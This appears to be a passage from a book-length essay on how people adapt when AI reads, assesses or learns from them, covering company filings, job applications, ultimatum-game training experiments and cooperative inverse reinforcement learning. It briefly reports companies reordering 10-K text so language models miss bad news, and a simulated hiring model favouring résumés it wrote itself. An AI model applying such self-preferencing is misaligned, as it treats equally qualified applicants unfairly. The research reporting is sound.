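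Cao and colleagues have two answers. They controlled for misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the estimate barely changed. They also compared the third of filings that had the most machine downloads to the third that had the fewest. Use of listed words relative to Harvard words moved in parallel in the two groups until 2011, then diverged. If heavily downloaded companies simply reacted more strongly to good and bad times, the groups should also have diverged during the crisis.

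Company size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Large companies attract more machine downloads, and the paper's equation lets only the effect of machine downloads change after 2011, holding the effects of size and human downloads constant. Anything that made large companies choose their words more carefully after 2011, such as new advice from lawyers, could look like a response to machines. Human analysts could also learn from the list, and investors can recognise "restatement" as bad news without software. The 2011 cutoff is also slightly imprecise, because a draft of Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009.

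The study includes no direct observation of anyone checking a draft against the list. The closest evidence is an anecdote about Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, who took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up. Still, the timing and the choice of words make the list a likely cause of the change. There is stronger evidence that the wording changed than that companies had only machine readers in mind.

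### Who gains from a better tone

If every company could polish its language for free, tone would soon mean nothing. Cao and colleagues used a small mathematical model to explain why companies differ. An investor's program receives a signal made up of the company's true value, the tone that managers add, and noise from parsing errors. Let V be the variance of the true value, which measures how uncertain it is, and N the variance of the noise. Managers gain k for each unit by which the share price rises. Adding an amount a of tone costs them c × a², because it risks lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The amount that suits them best is

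a = kV / (4c(V + N)).

In the formula, if N starts out equal to V and better formatting removes all the noise, a doubles, because traders rely more on a clearer signal. A company that makes its tables easier to parse therefore has more reason to polish its prose. This result assumes that traders don't fully correct for the added tone, and the paper acknowledges that they might learn to over time.

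The model predicts more polishing at companies that need to raise money, which gain more from a high share price (a larger k), and less at companies likely to face lawsuits (a larger c). The decline in listed words relative to Harvard words was about a third larger at the quarter of companies with the greatest need for outside finance than at the rest. This evidence is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce such a difference about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence on lawsuits is stronger, with a decline 40 per cent smaller at the quarter of companies with the highest litigation risk.

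Such uneven responses can distort comparisons between companies, as they did between the valve and pump notes. A company that needs a loan may look healthier than one that fears a lawsuit, even when both are in the same condition. Cao and colleagues found that tone, measured with the 2011 list, became worse at predicting share returns after 2011. Managed language could explain this, but so could investors who read the paper and traded on its findings until the opportunity disappeared.

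Executives may manage their voices as well. The researchers used software to rate the emotion in recordings of 43,462 earnings calls from 2010 to 2016. At companies with more machine downloads, the software rated voices as more positive, by 0.28 standard deviations, and very slightly more excited. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts. This result is only a correlation, because the voice test has no event like the publication of the word list that would allow a before-and-after comparison.

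### Filings as training data

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that interprets words in the context of their sentence, so swapping one word for a synonym is less likely to fool it. Cao and colleagues used its release for a second test. The public download log had ended by then, so they estimated machine readership in two other ways. One was the share of a company's stock owned by investors who had advertised AI jobs. The other, which a company can hardly influence, was the supply of information technology graduates in the states where its investors had their headquarters.

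They then compared annual reports from before 2018 with those from 2019, using a version of BERT called FinBERT to find negative sentences in the section where managers discuss the year's results. By both measures, negative sentences declined more at companies with more AI-equipped investors. This makes it less likely that the 2011 result was a coincidence, but the test covers only one year of reports after BERT's release. The paper that introduced FinBERT is from 2020, so companies probably could not have tested their 2019 drafts on it. They may have used other software, or written more positively without testing their drafts.

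FinBERT also provides evidence for the fourth link, because its developers trained it on 10-Ks, transcripts of conference calls and analysts' reports. *Context Language Modeling and Multimodal Data in Finance* describes RoBERTa-Fin, a family of models trained on financial regulatory text, which classified financial documents more accurately than general models did. Company filings therefore become training data, and some of the filings used probably date from after 2011. The effect of managed tone on these models appears to be undocumented. Cao and colleagues used FinBERT to measure tone but did not test whether managed tone had affected FinBERT.

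Polishing reports could be harmless, for example to an investment fund that wants a model to understand next year's reports, which companies will also polish. If the fund trains the model on polished reports together with what later happened to each company, the model can learn which bland phrases tend to precede trouble. A model trained on the text alone has no outcomes to check the text against, and may treat a polished account of a bad year as neutral. Researchers could test this by training one model on filings from before 2011 and another on later filings, then comparing how well each recognises companies that were about to restate their accounts.

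### Companies that write for chatbots

Investors now put filings into general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which do not depend on a published list of negative words. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reported that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. It named no such company, and its evidence comes from a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago. Levy's students are allowed to reorder the paragraphs of a 10-K but not rewrite them. Reordering can produce a more favourable response because some models are less likely to look at the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

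If companies did the same with real filings, human readers could lose information even though every word was still there. Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026) found in *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K* that the order in which companies list their risks is informative, although no rule requires them to rank risks by importance. A risk near the top, or one that has moved up since last year, deserves closer attention. A company that arranged its risks to suit a language model would remove this signal.

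Companies can also withhold information. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* treats the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment, and finds that companies whose information AI processes more heavily then reduced their voluntary disclosures. The paper attributes this to language models sometimes inventing facts, which makes a company's silence harder to notice and leads investors to discount what it does disclose, so disclosing brings less benefit. Investors processed information faster after the launch, but the study found no net improvement in the quality of that information. Withholding would be harder to detect in training data than managed tone.

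Much of the advice companies receive is more innocent. DFIN (2026), which sells software for preparing filings, tells companies to tag data accurately and to use one name for each business segment and each measure of profit, so that AI summaries leave nothing out. These changes make filings more legible to machines and should help human readers too.

Companies are delegating some of the writing to AI. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports that generative AI produced up to 4.5 per cent of new disclosure text in 2024. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60 per cent of investor-relations staff used AI at work. *More Than Human*, a study of conference calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than the rest. But managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it, which suggests that the positive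 tone came more from the software than from an intent to deceive.

Professor Bar-Hava, whose argument The D&O Diary (2025) summarises, wants tone to count as a material part of a company's disclosures and linguistic choices to be monitored as closely as accounting choices. That would be difficult even for a regulator with good software, because a filing does not record whether a cheerful paragraph comes from a good year, a language model's habits or a manager who wants to impress an algorithm. Developers who train future financial models on these filings have the same difficulty, and nobody appears to have measured how much the new kinds of adaptation affect their models.

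## Job applicants who expect to be judged by an AI

Companies could look up the words that investors' software counted against them. Job applicants seldom have such a list, so they have to guess what a hiring program scores highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examines these guesses and how people act on them, in twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor, a difference the researchers call the AI assessment effect. It is a recording effect, since people changed their answers before any AI had scored them. The studies cover the first three links of the chain, up to the recorded answers, but nobody trained a model on those answers.

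### What applicants say about themselves

Employers use games made by the company Equalture to assess applicants. The researchers began by surveying 1,421 people who had just played them. Equalture had not told these players who or what would judge their performance, but most suspected an algorithm. Those who suspected it more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12, and the survey relied on people noticing and admitting their own adjustments.

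The researchers then ran a small field test on the freelancing site Upwork. They advertised the same event-planning job twice, once with an AI assessor and once with a human recruiter, and asked applicants to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Among the 278 applicants, the average rating was 4.41 in the AI group and 4.02 in the recruiter group. The researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

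Online experiments with random assignment removed that problem. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. The average analytical score was 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment, while the average intuitive score was 4.20 under AI assessment and 4.82 under human assessment. Both gaps are just over 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was 0.3 standard deviations in a representative sample of 1,166 Americans who imagined applying for a job.

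Another experiment included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed, which gives a rough baseline. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting to be assessed at all therefore accounts for 0.18 of the 0.43-point increase, and expecting an AI rather than a human accounts for the other 0.25. People who expected an AI also presented themselves as less creative and less inclined to take risks than those who expected a human.

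### A belief about what machines value

The researchers' explanation is that people believe AI gives more weight to analysis than to feeling or intuition. In the college experiment, participants rated how strongly their assessor would prioritise analytical qualities, averaging 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. People who held this belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because analytical people may expect others to value analysis.

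A better test is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too. The researchers did this using a task with a small but real reward. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the ranking helped decide who could join a pool of paid research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom), so a lower score means a more analytical self-description. The table shows the median scores.

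| Participants | Algorithm assesses | Person assesses | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20, after writing why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21, after writing why the algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19, when an AI assessed first and a person made the final decision |

When people questioned their belief about the algorithm, the effect disappeared. When they argued that it could handle emotion and intuition, they described themselves as more intuitive than people facing a human assessor did. This is good evidence that the belief matters, but asking people to write about whether an algorithm can handle emotion comes close to telling them which answer to give. Many people also quit at the writing task. In the second experiment in the table, 196 people dropped out of the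 writing group, compared with 27 and 28 in the others, so those who stayed may have been unusually compliant.

The results also complicate the researchers' advice to employers. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, their Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, urges employers to tell candidates exactly what an AI evaluates, including qualities such as creativity and intuition. That would correct a mistaken belief. But people who learned that an AI rewards intuition would probably claim more of it, as participants did in the experiment, replacing one distortion with another. Employers can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet, because the European Union, Illinois and New York City have passed laws that require openness about AI assessment.

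### Where the 27 per cent comes from

The most widely repeated result is that 27 per cent of candidates would have been selected only if an AI assessed them. This figure is hypothetical, as no employer selected anyone. It comes from the experiment with the no-assessment group, in which participants answered the same five questions twice, at least four days apart. About 390 of them expected an AI to assess them on one occasion and a human on the other. The researchers then supposed that an employer wanted people with an average analytical score above 6 out of 7. Twenty-seven per cent scored above 6 when they expected an AI but not when they expected a human.

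This number depends heavily on the cut-off. The average score in this group was 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.52 under human assessment, so many people were close to the cut-off. Raising one of the five answers by one point would add 0.2 to a person's average, which could be enough to cross it. The paper reports similar patterns for other cut-offs, though *Verzerrte Darstellung* (2025), an article by the same researchers for German personnel managers, gives the figure as "up to" 27 per cent.

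Some people would also cross the cutoff by chance, because people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice. Correcting for this would mean subtracting the share who passed only under human assessment, which the paper's main text doesn't give. Scores changed more when the assessor changed than when it stayed the same, so chance doesn't explain everything. But 27 per cent is best read as the share of people whose result could change under one strict rule, not as an estimate of how many hiring decisions AI assessment changes.

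### From a questionnaire to a real job

Most participants were paid research volunteers with little to lose. Real applicants have a stronger reason to say what they think the assessor wants, but they may also have to back it up in a later interview. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in practice. The Upwork result, about a quarter of a standard deviation, is the only estimate from people applying for an ordinary job.

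The studies also measured how people described themselves, not how they work. Goergen and colleagues make this distinction and add that long-term data are missing. One of them, Emanuel de Bellis, went further in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), saying "We become what we believe AI wants to see". But the experiments show that people describe themselves differently for a few minutes. Finding out whether anyone becomes more analytical would require following people for years.

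Beliefs about AI may change too. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a divorce may stop thinking of AI as a calculator. So far there is little sign that experience weakens the effect. In the representative sample, it did not depend significantly on people's knowledge of AI or how often they used it, and it was stronger among younger people. But that study compared different people at one time, so it can't show what happens as the same people get used to better systems. Other qualities may also respond. Orji (2025), in a dissertation on recorded video interviews, found that cues about the audience led interviewees to try harder to be liked, but not to promote their own abilities more.

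### Letting an AI write for the AI

An applicant can also delegate the writing. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people may do this more when an AI is the judge. They paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs each, a task that companies also use to produce training data for image models. Half expected ChatGPT to grade their captions and half expected a graduate student. In both groups, each caption in the top 30 per cent for its photograph earned a dollar.

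People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote slightly longer ones, averaging 251 characters instead of 229. For a given length, both human graders and ChatGPT rated these captions lower, by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation. The ChatGPT group also pasted text into 20.1 per cent of their captions, compared with 10.4 per cent in the other group. Pasting suggests outside help but doesn't prove it. However, when later offered a reward for accuracy, 29 people said that detection software would probably flag their work as AI-generated. The groups may have differed because people expect a human reader to disapprove. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators at a charity marked down cover letters that looked like ChatGPT's work.

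The doubling is less certain than it looks, because 26 people who pasted text into almost every caption produced most of the pasted captions. The result therefore depends heavily on which group they happened to join. Delegation doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions with pasted text tended to get better grades.

### What a tailored application used to prove

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a signal can be credible if it takes effort to produce and capable people can produce it with less effort than others. On this view, a cover letter written for one particular job is useful evidence even if its contents are dull, because a weak or uninterested applicant would not have bothered to write it. Using a language model removes most of the effort, so the letter becomes weaker evidence.

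Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the consequences on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short jobs by sending a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade proposals on nine criteria, with 0 to 2 points for each. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer had understood the task, and four concerned general quality, such as clear English. The total was

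score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no tailoring points.

Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average to read a job post and send a proposal. When the same worker took longer, the proposal was usually better tailored. Hired workers who had taken longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay for tailoring, though they couldn't see how long a worker had spent on the proposal.

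| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score, proposals written with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

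The last row matters most because it explains why employers would stop paying for good proposals. It rests on only 1,659 hires in the later period, but that is enough to rule out a relation as strong as the earlier one. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a good result, but the text no longer showed how long the worker had spent. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well.

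ChatGPT changed more than the proposals. It also helps people write code, which may have made a worker's own skill less important to the result, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The timing nevertheless suggests that AI writing made proposals matter less in hiring. Scores jumped when the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023, even when Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's proposals with that worker's earlier ones. The effect of a better proposal on hiring fell further at about the same time.

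Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses by fitting an economic model to the market before ChatGPT and simulating it without written signals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once employers gave more weight to price. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The simulation probably exaggerates the change so far, since real proposals still had some influence on employers in 2024.

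### What a screening model would inherit

A screening model learns from past applications and a label for each, such as an expert's rating or whether the employer hired the person. Galdin and Silbert say they did not build their own score this way because what predicted success before ChatGPT depended on how applicants and employers behaved at the time. Their figures suggest that a model that had learned from the old hires to value tailoring would rank an ordinary AI-written proposal near the top, since the average proposal from the site's AI tool scored more than two standard deviations above the pre-ChatGPT average.

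Retraining on recent hires would fix the ranking but not bring back the lost information. Because the text would be a poor guide to who does well, the retrained model would probably rely on reputation, as employers now do. That would disadvantage newcomers, who have none. In the simulation's estimates, reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

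The shift towards analytical self-descriptions can also change how applicants rank, because it is larger for some people than others, and a model can't distinguish an analytical applicant from one who sounds analytical because they expect the AI to favour it. If an employer then trained a new model on the people an earlier one had selected, analytical self-descriptions would be common among its examples of success. The new model would favour those descriptions, so the applicants' belief about AI would become true.

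AI-written applications could spread in the same way. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, with a language model choosing the shortlist. Applicants who had used the same model to write their résumés were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own. If those shortlists became training data, the next model could learn to treat résumés written by the earlier model as a sign of a good worker. The study found that simple interventions cut the bias by more than half.

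Commercial screening models train on past candidates. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested one that had learned from over 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. It scores transcripts of interviews that applicants record alone, answering set questions. Of the 2,535 real applicants invited to a recorded interview, only 40 per cent completed it, compared with 68 per cent of a much smaller group invited to a live video call. Telling people that an AI would assess them lowered completion by a further 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A model trained on completed interviews would therefore have no data on how most of the invited applicants answer, mainly because of the recorded format rather than the AI assessment.

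The tool's scores still predicted who would be in a new or more senior job a year later at least twice as well as recruiters' scores did. This is the best evidence that adaptation does not have to ruin a screening model, since many of the applicants knew that an AI would judge them. But over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found jobs because other employers' software scored the same answers highly.

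UniDistance's *Detecting True Cooperativeness* offers some further reassurance from an online experiment. When people had a reason to fake, models trained on written self-descriptions predicted their actual cooperativeness better than models that used personality tests. A language model could also detect from the text whether the writer had such a reason. The researchers could check the predictions against how people behaved when cooperation affected their pay, which few employers can do.

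Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed screening model became worse because it trained on adapted or AI-written applications. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, some applicants expected an AI to judge them and others expected a hiring team to, and all answered similar questions. Researchers could test for the effect by training one model on each group's transcripts and comparing how well the two models predict later employment.

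## Players who changed their choices to teach an AI

The job applicants who called themselves analytical wanted an AI to choose them, but people can also change what they do to teach an AI something. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis studied this in a series of bargaining experiments, which cover the first three links of the chain. Players learned that an AI would train on their choices, and the researchers recorded how those choices changed, but they report results about the players, not about a trained model.

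The bargaining task is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. But people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the total, which costs them money but costs the proposer more.

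If the proposer can learn, rejections can also change later offers. Suppose an AI tries to keep as much as it can of $10, and in past data 80 per cent of responders accepted $2 and 95 per cent accepted $4. The AI offers $2, because that earns it $6.40 on average, compared with $5.70 for offering $4. If only 60 per cent accept $2, that offer earns $4.80 on average, so the AI offers $4 instead. Responders who reject $2 can therefore get better offers for people who play against the AI later.

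### A few cents for a fairer machine

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people would change their choices to teach an AI. In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds as responders. In each round they received an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. Half the offers came with a human silhouette and half with an AI icon.

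The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these players saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would be used for training. The other 103 players heard nothing about training and saw no webcam picture.

Players who thought they were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, but no more of the fair ones. The paper shows the rates only in charts, but its test results imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers. That is close in size to the shift in how people described themselves when they expected an AI to assess their college application.

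Rejecting unfair offers to teach the AI cost players very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5 per cent of what the player had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, and rejecting all twelve unfair offers would have lowered a player's expected bonus by 5 cents. Other experiments have found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so people might reject fewer offers to teach an AI if doing so cost them a day's pay.

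The players also had a selfish reason to teach. The follow-up session paid 15 per cent instead of 5, so someone who trained the AI to make better offers could earn more overall. The second experiment therefore added a group who would never face the AI they trained. Of the 335 players, 127 expected to face it themselves, 107 were told that only other participants would, and 101 were told nothing about training.

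Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the players who weren't told about AI training. The gap was about 0.62 standard deviations for people training the AI for themselves and 0.69 for people training it for others. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, so hope of a better offer next time can't be the main explanation. Both training groups also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had counted as fair. That had not happened in the first experiment, so the line players drew between fair and unfair may not be very stable.

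Whether the offer appeared to come from a person or an AI didn't clearly matter in either experiment. Most earlier studies had found that people accept low offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suggest that a plain silhouette doesn't provoke the anger that a real person or a photograph does.

### Teaching, or feeling watched

Players who trained the AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. TRIADS, the university's data science institute, which funded the project, describes another version of the experiment in which players learned that nobody in the study would encounter the AI. The results were much the same, which is evidence against this explanation.

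But it also makes teaching a less obvious explanation, because it is unclear whom the lesson would help. Only the training groups saw the webcam, so they may have rejected more low offers partly because they felt watched. Either way the shift is a recording effect, but the difference would matter to a developer, because feeling watched and trying to teach may change people's behaviour in different directions.

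The researchers also did not specify how the AI would learn. A player might have pictured a program that copies responders, one designed to be fair, or one that searches for the lowest offer people will accept. Rejecting $2 would be a useful lesson for only some of these programs. The researchers expect that people would adapt to the learning method if they knew it, and would punish low offers more if they knew the AI was designed to maximise its own earnings.

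The researchers did not ask players about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's news release about the later experiments. Kool thought the task might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said.

### Two or three days later

The larger study, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 players. Players again changed their choices to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves.

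The new finding was that players who had trained an AI kept to their changed behaviour in a second session, even after the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train one. The first session had taken only about five minutes, and players came back two or three days later, Kool told the magazine Government Technology.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, but five minutes is a short time to form one. Players may instead have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or they may have decided during the first session that $2 out of $10 is an insult and still thought so in the later one. The experiments also don't show whether the change lasts for months or carries over to other kinds of bargaining.

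Whatever the cause, the persistence of the changed behaviour makes the baseline harder to measure. The workers in the Chinese phone factory went back to their own methods as soon as the visitor had gone, so a hidden observer could see both ways of working. If a developer stopped recording the ultimatum game and watched the same players for a few days, the developer would see little difference and might conclude that the training data were undistorted. To find the baseline, the developer would need to watch people who had never heard of the training.

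A lasting change would also make it harder to call the recorded choices distorted. If people kept their new standards in the situation where the model will be used, those choices would predict their behaviour well, because the request for data had changed the people.

### When selfish players should accept

In the experiments up to 2024, players trained an AI that would make offers. A player who cared about fairness would reject low offers, but so would a selfish player who planned ahead and expected to meet the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these two motives by reversing the AI's role. Players still decided whether to accept offers, but the AI they trained would respond to offers that they or other participants made in a follow-up session.

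A selfish player who expects to propose splits to the AI later should accept every offer. Accepting $1 earns the player money now and trains the AI to accept $1 when the player makes the offer. In three experiments, the players training the AI still rejected unfair offers.

This is good evidence that they were not planning for their own gain. The researchers also infer that players relied more on intuition, driven by social norms, than on deliberation. That is less certain, because it assumes that fairness is the quick, intuitive choice and that choosing profit takes deliberation. A player can decide after careful thought that a few cents are not worth teaching a machine to put up with greed, and another may reject the offer because the reversed incentives are confusing, but the rejection looks the same in every case.

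Treiman and colleagues point out that mathematical work on people who manipulate a model's training data usually assumes they respond to the model in whatever way serves them best. A developer who corrected the data on that assumption would expect people to accept too many low offers when training an AI responder, and would adjust for a bias that these players did not have.

People may also want to teach an AI something much worse than fairness. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. This was not a controlled experiment, but the users' lessons did reach a working model.

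### The notice that most people skipped

Outside a laboratory, people usually learn from a privacy notice that an AI will train on their data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) examined whether such a notice is enough to change behaviour. In the first of two experiments, some players could choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to contribute, and most did not read the information.

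Players who agreed without reading behaved much like players who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, brief and detailed notices produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

Knowing that an AI is being trained therefore seems to matter less than paying attention to what the training is for. But players chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness, in which case they would have rejected more low offers anyway.

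If the finding holds, most data from online shopping or chatbots may contain little deliberate teaching, since few people read the terms. Data from people who have a clear idea of the model they are helping to build, as paid raters often do, should contain more. Data that mix the two groups are hard for a developer to interpret, because the same choice can mean different things depending on whether the person read the notice.

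### Showing and doing

Researchers who build machines that learn from demonstrations often see teaching as an advantage, though so far it has looked like a source of error. Many of them use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but ordinary behaviour can be a poor guide to goals. Someone who walks straight from the door to the coffee machine shows that they like coffee, but not whether they would mind stepping on the rug in the next room.

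In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), the psychologist Mark Ho (not the Chien-Ju Ho of the bargaining experiments) and his colleagues compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it. Participants moved through a grid on a screen. Some earned a bonus for their own performance, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. In one version, tiles of certain colours were safe, and participants lost points for stepping on the others. Someone who only wants to reach the goal can take the shortest safe route, from which an observer learns about one or two colours. Someone who wants to show which tiles are safe has a reason to wander across every safe colour and walk conspicuously around the harmful ones.

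The demonstrators changed their routes in the ways that the researchers' model of teaching predicted. Standard learning algorithms also inferred the goals better from these demonstrations than from ordinary performance, even though such algorithms assume that a person is just doing the task.

The detours are better data than the baseline for teaching a robot which tiles are safe, but they are a distortion if the robot should copy an efficient route. The same problem arises when people film household chores to train robots.

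*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents a mathematical model of a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The paper shows that a person who acts as if the robot were not there will often do worse than one who considers what the robot will infer from their actions.

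In one of their examples, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to the person and a staple 51 cents. Without the robot, the person would make two staples, worth $1.02, since one of each is worth only $1.00. But a robot that started with no idea of the two values would see the two staples, conclude that the person prefers staples, perhaps by a lot, and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50. The person's own work is then worth 2 cents less, but the robot's is worth $4.10 more.

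A robot that expects such teaching can learn more from the same action. If it sees the person make two staples, it can infer that a paperclip is worth less than about 45 cents to them, because someone who valued the two more equally would have made one of each. That inference doesn't hold if the person chose staples without trying to teach the robot.

The theory assumes that the person wants the machine to succeed and knows roughly how it learns. Neither assumption is reliable outside the model. The players in the 2023 experiments did not know how the AI would learn, and an AI proposer playing to keep the money would have been their opponent. Job applicants want an offer, whether or not the screening model assesses them accurately.

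### What one rejection reveals

An invented example shows how the same knowledge of being recorded can make data worse or better. Suppose half of all players care mainly about fairness and half care mainly about money, and a developer wants to tell which is which from their response to one low offer. When no AI is learning from them, fairness-minded players reject the offer 60 per cent of the time and money-minded players 10 per cent of the time. Since the two types are equally common, the probability that someone who rejects the offer is fairness-minded is

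0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.86, or 86 per cent.

Now the players learn that they are training an AI. Fairness-minded players reject the offer 80 per cent of the time. Money-minded players reject it 40 per cent of the time, because many of them also want to teach the AI to be fair. Rejections become more common, but the probability that a player who rejects the offer is fairness-minded falls to 0.80 / 1.20, or 67 per cent.

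Teaching could also have made the two types easier to tell apart. If each wanted the AI to understand what they care about, fairness-minded players might reject the offer 90 per cent of the time and money-minded players only 5 per cent. The probability that a player who rejected the offer was fairness-minded would then be 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95 per cent.

| | No AI training | Training blurs the types | Training sharpens the types |
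|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-minded players who reject | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Money-minded players who reject | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| All players who reject | 35% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Chance that a player who rejects is fairness-minded | 86% | 67% | 95% |
| Players whose type the developer guesses correctly | 75% | 70% | 92.5% |

The last row assumes that the developer guesses "fairness-minded" after a rejection and "money-minded" after an acceptance. The sharpened data are much better than the baseline by that measure. But they are worse for predicting how often people reject low offers in ordinary life, because they show a rate of 47.5 per cent when the true figure is 35.

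### Reading a person literally or as a teacher

A developer who knew which column of the table applied could make the right inference in each case, but using the wrong column leads to errors. Suppose the learner uses the ordinary rates of 60 and 10 per cent when the players are in the blurred case. After one rejection, it calculates an 86 per cent chance that the player is fairness-minded, when the correct figure is 67 per cent.

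More data from the same player would make the learner more confident without correcting the mistake. If a player rejects three such offers and the choices are independent, the learner's figure rises to 99.5 per cent, but the correct figure is 89 per cent. The learner would therefore be wrong about one such player in nine, while its figure implies one in 217.

The opposite mistake is to assume that players are teaching when they are just playing. A learner that expects the sharpened rates of 90 and 5 per cent will then be 95 per cent sure after a single rejection, when it should be 86 per cent sure. It will misjudge one rejecting player in seven instead of the one in nineteen it expects, and it may act too soon because it treats one rejection as enough.

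*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions a machine can make about the person it learns from. A literal learner assumes the person is just doing the task, while a pedagogic learner assumes the person is choosing actions to teach it. Milli and Dragan proved that the literal assumption is more robust when the person and the machine want the same outcome.

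The argument starts with a literal learner, which makes the best possible use of the behaviour of a person who is just doing the task. If the person starts teaching by choosing actions that suit this learner, the result stays the same or improves. If the learner then switches to the pedagogic reading, which makes the best use of a teacher's behaviour, the result again stays the same or improves. But if a pedagogic learner is paired with a person who is just doing the task, the result can be no better than the literal learner's and may be worse. The best of the four pairings is therefore a pedagogic learner with a teacher, and the worst is a pedagogic learner with a person who is just doing the task. Experiments with human data supported the theory and showed how sensitive the pedagogic assumption is to errors about the person.

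In the bargaining example, a literal learner that meets players in the sharpened case reaches 86 per cent confidence when it could reach 95. It wastes some information and may need a second choice from the player before it acts. For most purposes, that is a less harmful mistake than acting too soon.

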